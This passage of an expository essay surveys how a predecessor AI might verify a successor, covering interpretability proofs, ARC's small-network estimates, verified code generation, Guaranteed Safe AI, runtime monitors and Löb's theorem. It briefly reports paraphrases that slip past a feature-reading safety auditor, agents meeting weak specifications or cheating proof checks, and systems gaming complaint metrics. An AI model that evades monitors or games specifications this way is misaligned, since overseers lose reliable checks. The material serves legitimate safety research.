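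The guarantee also covers the whole range of inputs, whereas most proofs in the verification competition cover a tiny region. But a 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, even though a typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong. A predecessor could partly work around this. The calculation shows which combinations passed, so a written filter could accept the model's answer only for inputs the proof covers.

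### Why small errors add up

The sub-cubic procedures don't go through the three-number combinations, so they must rely more on the explanation. One shortcut groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group. Another replaces a 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a simpler one, in which the score depends only on the number that receives the attention. The guaranteed accuracy falls to about 70% or less, even though the simpler table seems a good approximation, since the main component of the original is about 600 times as large as the next.

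Some of the loss is avoidable. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where both depend on y. When y is 0, f is 0 and g is within 0.1 of 0. When y is 1, f is 10 and g is within 0.1 of −10. The sum is never below −0.1, but minimising f and g separately gives −10.1, because it allows y to be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. For each value of y, subtracting g's average from g and adding it to f before minimising gives −0.1. This trick accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table. Gross and colleagues knew where to use it because their explanation had shown which parts of the model vary a lot and which barely vary.

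Errors that look like noise, with no known pattern, are harder to deal with. Gross and colleagues call them structureless. The table of attention scores is the product of several weight matrices. Approximating the finished table introduces only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less work, but a proof must then allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

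For example, suppose a layer adds up 10,000 leftover terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is usually around 1 in size. A proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for a total of 100. Suppose the next layer multiplies each of 10,000 such totals by 0.01 and adds up the results. The new total is again usually around 1 in size, but the proof has to allow for 10,000.

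Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least for people, of why such errors don't build up in real networks. A predecessor could still calculate the errors' combined effect exactly, but the explanation was meant to make that calculation unnecessary.

### Better explanations and automatic ones

Proofs can also help settle what a network is doing. Some networks are trained to take two rearrangements and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two research teams had given different accounts of how these networks work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined such networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, mainly ones trained on the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects.

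One part of the mechanism is simple enough to check by hand. A rearrangement is even if it takes an even number of swaps, and odd otherwise. Let s be 1 if the first rearrangement is even and −1 if it is odd, and define t in the same way for the second. Then

1 − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)

is 1 when s and t are equal and −1 when they differ. The combined rearrangement is even in the first case and odd in the second, so two units are enough to rule out half of the 120 answers. Larger groups of units do the rest, using sets of points that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves.

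Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned their explanation into a procedure like those of Gross and colleagues. It ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Both earlier explanations had seemed plausible to experts, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from either, and their attempts at a proof exposed gaps that the experts had missed.

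Their procedure must never overstate the accuracy, even when given a false explanation. Like the proofs in Necula's scheme, an explanation can therefore come from an untrusted source, including the successor itself. The practical gain was small, however, because there are only 14,400 pairs to try and the guarantee was below 95% for more than half of the networks.

Researchers had to work out each of these proofs by hand, for one task and one kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to automate the work with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with a single list of features. Only a few features are active for any one input. The proof would follow the features from layer to layer while keeping track of the error in the description:

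error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer)

Here K is a limit on how sensitive the layer is to changes in its input. Part of the new error arises because features affect one another. A ReLU may be on when two features are active together and off when either is active alone, so adding up their separate effects gives the wrong answer.

The method gives informative bounds for individual layers of one type, but none for a full model. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions, on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. When they kept only the most influential feature at each unit in the model's second layer, the crosscoders trained with the penalty preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features gave, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty should therefore make proofs easier. But even with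 every feature in place, crosscoders recovered only 13% of the last layer's contribution to the model's performance on the measure they used, compared with over 90% for the first layer.

### Explaining a model with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks researchers should learn to explain very small networks completely before they expect to explain large ones. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The networks it has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

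The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. After it reads the first number, p, its two units hold ReLU(p) and ReLU(−p), whose difference is p. After it reads the second number, q, they hold ReLU(q − p) and ReLU(p − q), whose difference is q − p, which is positive exactly when p is smaller. The trained model does nearly the same thing, but two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC calculated from this that the model should be wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, which closely matches its measured error rate.

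The next model has 32 weights and reads three numbers. ARC thinks it more or less understands this one. The model after that has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One of these roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds that. Using the same idea, ARC built a model with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other units have many connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its own design, so it still did not know exactly how the trained model does the task.

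ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy rather than a proof. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the model's weights instead of from trials. To be useful in practice, it should be at least as accurate as an estimate from random trials that use the same amount of computation.

This is a hard standard to meet because random trials take so little computation. For the 432-weight model, 10,000 trials take about 29 million multiplications and typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. That precision depends on the number of trials and not on the network's complexity, which a deduction has to deal with. ARC analysed the 10-weight model by dividing its inputs into regions where the output follows one linear formula, but the number of these regions grows exponentially as models get deeper. On the 32-weight model, ARC roughly matched random trials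 by exploiting approximate symmetries. It has issued a public challenge to do the same on the 432-weight model, which it would consider a major breakthrough.

ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting, for deciding whether an explanation is complete. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation relies on. For instance, checking that 10 weights have the right signs adds 10 bits, because a random model would pass with probability 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>. The explanation of the 10-weight model totals about 40 bits. ARC considers it complete because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to find the model. An explanation whose total is far higher than the selection needed has probably counted some consequence of the mechanism as a separate coincidence.

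These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a frontier model completely, but less so for a predecessor that needs only one property, because ARC's target is overall accuracy, which depends on everything the network does. It might be easy to keep the 432-weight model within limits with a written filter even if the model is impossible to explain fully.

### Estimates without proofs

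A mechanistic estimate avoids the problem of structureless errors by assuming that the errors are typical. In the example with 10,000 terms, someone who sees no relation between the signs would estimate that the total has a magnitude of around 1, while a proof would have to allow for a magnitude of 100. Gross and colleagues suggest such reasoning as one way around the problem.

ARC's largest success with this approach came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for networks of fully connected layers with random weights. The method estimates a network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

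The simplest case is a single ReLU whose input follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, without running it on sample inputs. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum approximately follows a bell curve again. The method uses the averages, variances and relations between units in one layer to calculate those in the next. For more precision, it also tracks cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

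Let n be the number of units in each layer and ε the typical error in the estimate. For a fixed number of layers, random trials take time proportional to n²/ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the method beat random trials by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than random trials.

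The method was particularly good at rare events. It estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 random trials, which would probably not produce the event even once. If the method worked for a trained successor, it could reveal a rare kind of failure that no test had yet triggered.

However, the guarantees hold only for a network at initialisation, before training has given the weights any structure. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call learned networks a key challenge and suggest treating their weights as partly structured and partly random. They think finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training. A predecessor that trains its own successor can keep such a record. The inputs must also follow a distribution that someone can write down, which is possible for a board game or a simulation but not for the questions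 people ask.

Even a good estimate is weaker than a certificate. ARC's earlier estimate that three conditions would all hold for one input in a billion is right only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the figure is one in a thousand, and an estimator that missed the connection would be too low by a factor of a million. A predecessor that kept retraining until the estimate looked good could also select a network the estimator was wrong about.

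### Stand-ins for large language models

Interpretability researchers often study large language models through stand-ins that are easier to read. Besides the crosscoder, two common types are the sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the activations at one point in the model, and the transcoder, which reproduces the computation of one block. Both have many features, few of which are active at once, and researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

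Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features stay the same when someone rewords the input. In their leading example, the features for a request concern growing a pathogen, so an auditor reading them would block the request. After a paraphrase, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

They tried this on stand-ins for five families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama, and compared the 20 most active features before and after each change to the text. The autoencoder for GPT-2 did worst. In its least stable layer, eight or nine of the 20 features remained after one word was replaced with a dictionary synonym, and about two remained after a language model rephrased the sentence. Even the most stable stand-in kept only about 11 after rephrasing. Some of these changes in features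 may be correct, because a dictionary synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence.

Ladner and Althoff also used a standard verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it describes, at every point in a region that contains the paraphrases. They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to keep this difference small. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. An improvement this large suggests that standard training had simply not targeted the property.

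The retrained autoencoder still gave little assurance about the features themselves. The verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 at every point in the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changes its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-synonym changes. An accurate stand-in should change when the model's computation changes, so no accurate interpretation can give a fragile model a stable explanation. A predecessor may therefore be able to explain its successor only after training it to be stable.

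Each certificate also applies to only one layer. To cover the whole model, the region that comes out of each layer would have to fit inside the region certified for the next, and the certified regions are still too small for this. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, they are too small by a factor of about five. An accurate stand-in may also have no feature for some unsafe behaviour, and an auditor reading its features would then see nothing wrong.

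### Can people read the neurons directly?

Researchers turned to stand-ins largely because the individual units, or neurons, in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, describes a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

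In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, an automated project interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against comparing the two figures directly because they measure different things.

Cammarata's results are even better for Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model. Cammarata analyzes each neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls them its poles. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, about 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary and published the essay without the technical paper that is to accompany it.

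If the finding holds up, it removes one of the difficulties that Ladner and Althoff found. Neurons are part of the model itself, so an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't depend on how closely a stand-in model copies the original. The finding would also give a predecessor a much better place to start looking for an argument.

But a label such as "pointed shapes" is far from a premise in a proof. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that it will be hard to guarantee that we know everything a neuron does. As an example, Nanda imagined that the neuron for pointed shapes might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is fanciful, but a proof that the successor never does something has to cover such combinations.

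The behaviour that a neuron's label leaves out also matters more in a proof than in an audit. thezvi describes Cammarata's central claim as allowing small offshoots and some use of weak activations. An audit can reasonably ignore these, but a proof has to bound their combined effect, and unless someone finds a pattern in them, they are structureless errors. In a model with a million poles, the unexplained 2% to 4% would add 20,000 to 40,000 poles whose effects nobody had described even roughly.

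### Turning a network into code

The most complete way to recover a network's structure is to write it out as an ordinary program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of internal numbers at each step. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly in tests. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. It then looks for patterns in the internal numbers and searches for short formulas that describe how they change.

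For example, one network learned to add two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit. Its internal numbers fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as the four possible values of two bits. One bit is the digit to output and the other is the digit to carry. From the transitions between clusters, MIPS produced a Python program with essentially these rules:

- The output is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1.
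- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

To add 3 and 1 (011 and 001 in binary), the program starts with a carry of 0. The lowest digits are both 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, so with the carry it again outputs 0 and carries 1. The last digits are both 0, so it outputs the carried 1. The result is 100, or 4. People learn this method at school, but MIPS recovered it from the weights. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones far longer than those in the tests.

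Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that the networks could learn perfectly, and MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of these 62 tasks. In some of the failures, noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the transition table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, the network did not work in discrete steps. For instance, MIPS failed when a network had to report which digit had appeared most often, because the network tracked this with a continuous quantity.

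Programs extracted this way are not always readable. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, MIPS turned it into code full of constants such as 198 and 483, which update five variables in ways that seem unrelated to the task. With simplification, the code stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs give the same results, and a predecessor might be able to use either, since the unsimplified one consists only of additions and subtractions and a computer can analyse it by linear algebra.

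The Dafny proof covers only the extracted program, and the network might still behave differently on some untested input. But a predecessor could make that difference irrelevant by running the program and discarding the network. Training would have served only to discover an algorithm, and the successor would be ordinary code with a proof. This is an attractive use of training wherever the learned behaviour fits into a program of manageable size. Lillicrap and Kording give reasons to doubt that any such program exists for recognising a cat or holding a conversation, and the tasks that MIPS solved don't test whether they are right.

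## Successors written as code with a proof, and the need for a specification

Instead of training its successor, a predecessor can write it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code behaves as intended. Even a trained network that nobody understands can do this. Premise 2 then holds in Steinhardt's original sense, since the predecessor chooses every line. But the proof only shows that the code has the property as written down, so much more depends on premise 5, that someone can write down the desired property precisely.

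### How a model writes a program and its proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure. A language model receives a specification with gaps for the program and the proof, and fills them in. A proof checker then either accepts the file or returns error messages, which the model uses in its next attempt.

In one of their tasks, the model must write a program that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The specification defines the value of a list: an empty list has the value 0, and any other list has the value of its first digit plus twice the value of the rest. For all lists v and w of 0s and 1s, the output must be another such list, with

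value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w)

The model may use any method of addition and any proof, but it may not change this statement. Bursuc and colleagues had to block several ways of cheating, such as replacing the required condition with "true" or assuming something false, from which anything follows.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a proof, for a Rust program that reverses the digits of a number. The program stores the digits it still has to process in `cur` and the digits it has already reversed in `res`. Starting from 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). Claude Opus 5.5 found an invariant for the program's loop, which is that finishing the reversal from the pair at any stage, using the specification's own rule, gives the same final answer. The model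 turned this into about 150 lines of Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, in roughly two minutes. The invariant was essentially the one in the benchmark's own proof, which the model had not seen.

Accepting this result requires trusting the checker and the specification, but not Claude, as in Necula's scheme for running code from untrusted sources. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) therefore propose letting AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and they mention a checker that is only 300 lines of Python. Serbanuta and colleagues also have to trust the software that translates Rust into Lean. They ran some of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the originals.

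### How often models succeed

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on thousands of mostly short tasks in three languages. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust), and 27% in Lean.

Results have improved quickly since then. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, studied CLEVER, a set of 161 short exercises that start from an English description. In CLEVER's original evaluation, no method completed more than one exercise from beginning to end. Sosso and colleagues found that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 could write a reasonable specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 feasible exercises.

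Serbanuta and colleagues worked on VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 programming-contest problems. When it came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, was given each program and its specification and produced an acceptable proof on its first attempt for only 14% of the problems. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about these programs in Lean, in about 35 hours and at a cost of $1,792. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Opus worked in a different proof language and could revise its proofs. Weaker models now do well too. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus the longest.

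Larger programs are harder to write and verify. In August 2026, Ye, Lou and colleagues (*Vero*) asked agents to write and verify 43 software projects, each with several modules. The best agent completed 27, and no agent proved any of the specifications for the hardest projects. Agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications, an example of Steinhardt's "I get to choose". In the harder projects, though, changing one part often broke proofs elsewhere.

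Even so, finding proofs is much less of a bottleneck than it was when the seL4 proof took 20 person-years. But each of these benchmarks supplied a specification or a short description of a well-defined task, and a predecessor may have no comparable statement of what its successor should do.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Writing a specification is difficult even for simple software. Ye and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps bank accounts, where one condition is that a newly created account must have a balance of 0. A program that resets every customer's balance to 0 whenever someone opens an account would meet this condition, so somebody has to think of other conditions that rule that out.

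*P³* (2026) describes a similar gap in two benchmarks whose specifications don't limit running time, though any customer would assume a limit. Agents sometimes met these specifications with programs that had valid proofs but took exponentially long to run, which made them useless in practice.

Sosso and colleagues found apparent errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Fifteen of the specifications used "P and Q" where they should have used "if P, then Q". For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list should meet the condition "if the list is not empty, the output is its largest number". If someone instead writes "the list is not empty, and the output is its largest number", no program can satisfy the condition for an empty list.

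A specification that is too weak can let a faulty program pass, whereas an impossible one makes the proof fail. Claude produced programs with valid proofs for 34 of the flawed specifications, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification was right. Another 13 exercises had ambiguous descriptions.

AI can help with this too, since the agents found these errors. The specifications they wrote themselves rarely had logical errors like these, but sometimes left out requirements. AI helps most when a short description and a few examples make the intention clear, as they usually do in a programming exercise. Even there, GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable specifications for only 48% of the VeriContest problems on its first attempt, compared with 92% for programs. Newer models may do better, but Opus's perfect score isn't evidence of this, because the benchmark supplied the specifications.

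A predecessor doesn't need to write a new specification if an existing program already behaves as required. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrite a function and prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. They produced verified improvements for 156 of 189 functions in one benchmark. This method could give a predecessor written as code a faster successor, but not one that makes better decisions.

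### Tasks that nobody can specify

A more basic objection to replacing trained successors with proved code is that a proof of correctness needs a specification. People often train a network because nobody can write down the rule for a task, such as recognising a face or judging whether an argument is good. Without that rule as a specification, nobody can prove that code does the task correctly.

This objection holds for faces and arguments, but people also train networks for tasks that have a precise goal and no known method of reaching it. The rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win, and a proof checker defines what counts as a valid proof. These tasks have a specification, so a predecessor can search for a program that meets it, or let a trained network propose answers and have written code check them.

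*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes turning learned knowledge into verified code as a form of capability reduction, because an AI system may be able to write down only some of what it knows. It gives the example of a physicist who could usually program a method they had discovered for steering a rocket, but could not program how they recognise their mother.

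Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they can learn, and that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software can run it just as well. This is true of the network that Michaud and colleagues turned into a short program for addition. But the new code must have a structure that supports proofs, because a direct copy of the network's arithmetic would be no easier to verify than the network. For face recognition, the proposal also needs a definition of the right answer. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI might need roughly human-level general intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, and that the method could then arrive too late.

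It helps to compare three things that a predecessor might want to prove about its successor.

The formula above is a complete specification of "It adds two numbers." It refers only to the program's inputs and output, and it fixes the output for every pair of numbers.

The specification "It never leaves this region" is also easy to write for the heater, where it means that the temperature stays below 24 °C. But this is a claim about a room, so the proof needs assumptions about how rooms warm up. The specification also doesn't determine most of the successor's behaviour, so even a heater that never turns on satisfies it.

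To turn "it acts as its makers would wish" into a specification, someone has to define what the makers would wish. We could write that in every situation s, the successor's action a must satisfy wish(a, s), but this leaves "wish" undefined. If we define it with a list of rules, the list will have gaps like the one in the bank example. If we train a network to predict what the makers would approve of, its mistakes become mistakes in the specification, as with a trained judge in a filter. The makers may also disagree with one another, or have no settled view about situations they never imagined.

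Writing a successor rather than training it doesn't help define the third property, which lacks a definition in either case. It does make it easier to prove narrower properties that someone can define, such as never sending data to an unapproved address, because the designer can structure the code with the proof in mind. This advantage is limited, since a written filter around a trained network could often enforce the same rule.

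An engineered successor might be worse than a trained one at acting as its makers wish. People can recognise a kind answer or a bad argument more reliably than they can define one, and training can pass on some of this judgement through examples. A successor that follows only the rules people could write down would lack it. Its makers would have firm guarantees about a few limits on its behaviour, but it would be a less suitable assistant.

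### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework for such guarantees. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

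The heater has all three: the assumed limits on how fast the room warms up, the rule that the room never reaches 24 °C, and the finite search.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide. At level 3, people write formal conditions for limited properties. Level 4 specifications use formal logic but rely on trained networks to recognise some human concepts. Level 7, the highest, would encode everything people might want in every context.

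They acknowledge that the higher levels are difficult. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would have to read beliefs from the network's weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, might track harm well until a capable system starts to optimise it, for example by discouraging people from complaining.

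They suggest that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images contain a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision, so they can state what a self-driving car must avoid without specifying its image recognition. This works when the harm is a physical event that a model can represent. It helps much less with a successor that might do harm by misleading someone.

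The framework does not require an engineered successor, because the verifier may check each output of a system that nobody understands. But Tegmark and Omohundro prefer one. They expect that powerful systems with proofs "will generally not be neural networks", and they want hardware that runs only code with a proof. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and start with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That guarantee would be valuable, but it would not rule out a break-in with a stolen password.

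Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. They infer from Gödel's completeness theorem, and from computers having finitely many states, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right for a fully described finite machine, because checking every state would either prove the property or reveal a violation. But that search would take impossibly long for a real computer, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a system is unsafe. It is still a good reason not to claim a guarantee.

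### From a world model to the world

In 2024, Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes several of Dickson's objections and answers them. Dickson's main point is that proofs apply to simplified models of the world, not to the world itself. For example, engineers proved properties of the Perseverance lander's software, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely on Mars. Dickson adds that the models would need detailed data about initial conditions, and that any guarantees would cover only short periods.

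The reply is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it doesn't predict the temperature. Similarly, the heater's proof needs an upper limit on how fast the room warms up, but not the position of every air molecule. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, like the heater's table of transitions.

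This is a good answer where engineers can find limits that are reliable and narrow enough to be useful. It is much less convincing for a successor that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model in which a person might do anything after any remark would be sound, but no remark could be proved harmless under it. A narrower model might permit useful proofs but be wrong about some people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them, which leaves open how to choose the set.

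The defenders also propose a monitor, a separate program that compares what happens while the system runs with what the world model allows, and switches to a simpler backup system if they disagree. A monitor for the heater could turn it off if the room ever warmed by more than 2 °C in a minute. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor tests that condition. This answers another commenter on the same post, who objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is useful only when the first sign of trouble comes early enough and a safe alternative exists. The sign may come too late when a successor gives advice, because the successor can't take the advice back once someone has followed it.

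Dickson's point about short periods also has some merit. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The defenders reply that short guarantees can still be useful. If a trusted backup controller can recover from any state in some region, the verifier only has to show that the main controller will stay in that region for the next couple of steps, and then repeat the check.

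Critics of the broader plan often support the narrower one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One objection is that verified software would not be competitive with generally capable AI. This fits the benchmark results. They are strong evidence that AI can produce verified software for well-defined jobs, but they provide little evidence about premise 4 for a successor that must do everything its predecessor does.

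### Written programs that keep learning

An engineered successor may also keep learning after its makers finish the proof. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot that adapts to the needs of the people it helps. Its makers could fully prove its original code, but much of its later behaviour would depend on what it learned in the home.

Suppose we change the written controller slightly, so that it turns the heater on whenever the room is colder than an adjustable threshold θ, which starts at 18 °C. Pressing a button marked "warmer" raises θ by half a degree, and pressing "cooler" lowers it by the same amount. The proof for θ = 18 doesn't cover the controller after people have pressed "warmer" 12 times. By then θ is 24, and the controller will heat a room that is already at 23.5 °C.

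The designer can fix this with a line of code that keeps θ at or below 22. The room then stays below 24 °C, as it did with the filter that permitted "on" only below 22 °C. The proof of this covers every sequence of button presses, so nobody has to predict what the controller will learn. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the view that mathematical guarantees are impossible for adaptive, fallible systems in unpredictable environments. The heater is a small counterexample, although its proof still assumes a limit on how unpredictable the room can be.

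Such a limit is harder to find when a program learns more than one number. Someone could write a short program, prove that it correctly carries out gradient descent, and install it with a network of random weights. On the first day, the successor would be engineered code with a proof. A year later, its behaviour would come mainly from weights that nobody chose, and for the purposes of verification it would be a learned successor. The proof would still be valid, but it would show only that the weights were updated by gradient descent. The same can happen even if the weights stay fixed, when a program stores notes or instructions and acts on them later.

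The world model may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could continue training while the system is in use, so that its predictions improve. But a proof that an action is safe according to one version of the model may not hold for the next version. The verifier would have to check the system again after each change, or prove safety for every model the updates could produce.

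A designer who can't prove a property for everything the program might learn can instead restrict when learning takes effect. The program could prepare an update but adopt it only if a sound checker approves the new version. If the checker returns "don't know", the program keeps its old behaviour, which remains safe as long as the assumptions behind the earlier proof still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider letting a system run only for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Either method could keep a learning program within its specification, but the program will learn little if the checker approves very few updates.

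## Guarantees over many generations of successors

A program that adopts only approved updates stays within its specification as long as every later version keeps the same rule. Premise 6 of the designed-artifact reply similarly assumes that the guarantee carries over to the generations that follow the first successor.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can inspect

In the 2013 exchange, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to think of a long series of AI systems, each of which builds the next. A designer can study the first system in detail, but the millionth will use design principles that the designer doesn't understand, and its builder will be much smarter than the designer. Nobody can apply Steinhardt's methods to a program that doesn't exist yet, because those methods follow the exact behaviour of a known program, for example by showing that a counter drops on every pass through a loop.

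Fallenstein therefore wanted to show that the millionth system is safe by reasoning about how it came to be built. It would be safe because the 999,999th builds only safe systems, the 999,999th would do so because of how the 999,998th chose it, and so on back to the first. This is a proof by induction, like the one for barrier functions, and it requires each system to act safely and build only systems that also meet both conditions. The first system has to reason this way too, because it can't foresee the millionth any better than the designer can.

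### Löb's theorem

In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein described a toy model in which an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. Building a successor counts as an action. Suppose the successor follows the same rule and uses the same formal system, T. The predecessor could try to argue that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that all the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

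Anyone who trusts T will accept this argument, but the predecessor can't carry it out inside T. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, such as T, can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only when it can also prove S. If T could prove this for every statement, it would also prove false ones such as "0 = 1". So the predecessor would have to prove the successor's future actions safe one by one, which is impossible if the successor will think of actions that the predecessor hasn't.

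A predecessor can avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its successor. If it adds to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can't approve another one that uses T, so each generation must use a weaker system than the last. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related principle in the HOL4 theorem prover, which required an extra assumption about very large infinite sets.

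The designers can also do the induction themselves. Suppose every generation contains the same written gate, which lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof in T that the action is safe. Each predecessor then only has to check that its successor contains the unaltered gate and cannot bypass it. Designers who trust T can conclude that every generation acts safely, and no generation has to prove that T is reliable. The drawback is that no generation may improve the gate or add to T, however smart it becomes.

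Steinhardt doubted that the obstacle mattered in practice. He found the argument for studying it very abstract and had seen no concrete example of a system that ran into it. People predict their own behaviour and each other's fairly reliably without running into it. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning isn't subject to Löb's theorem, but didn't think such reasoning was reliable enough. If someone copied Steinhardt's brain into a computer, and the copy tried to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes, Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with very different values or to stop early for lack of confidence.

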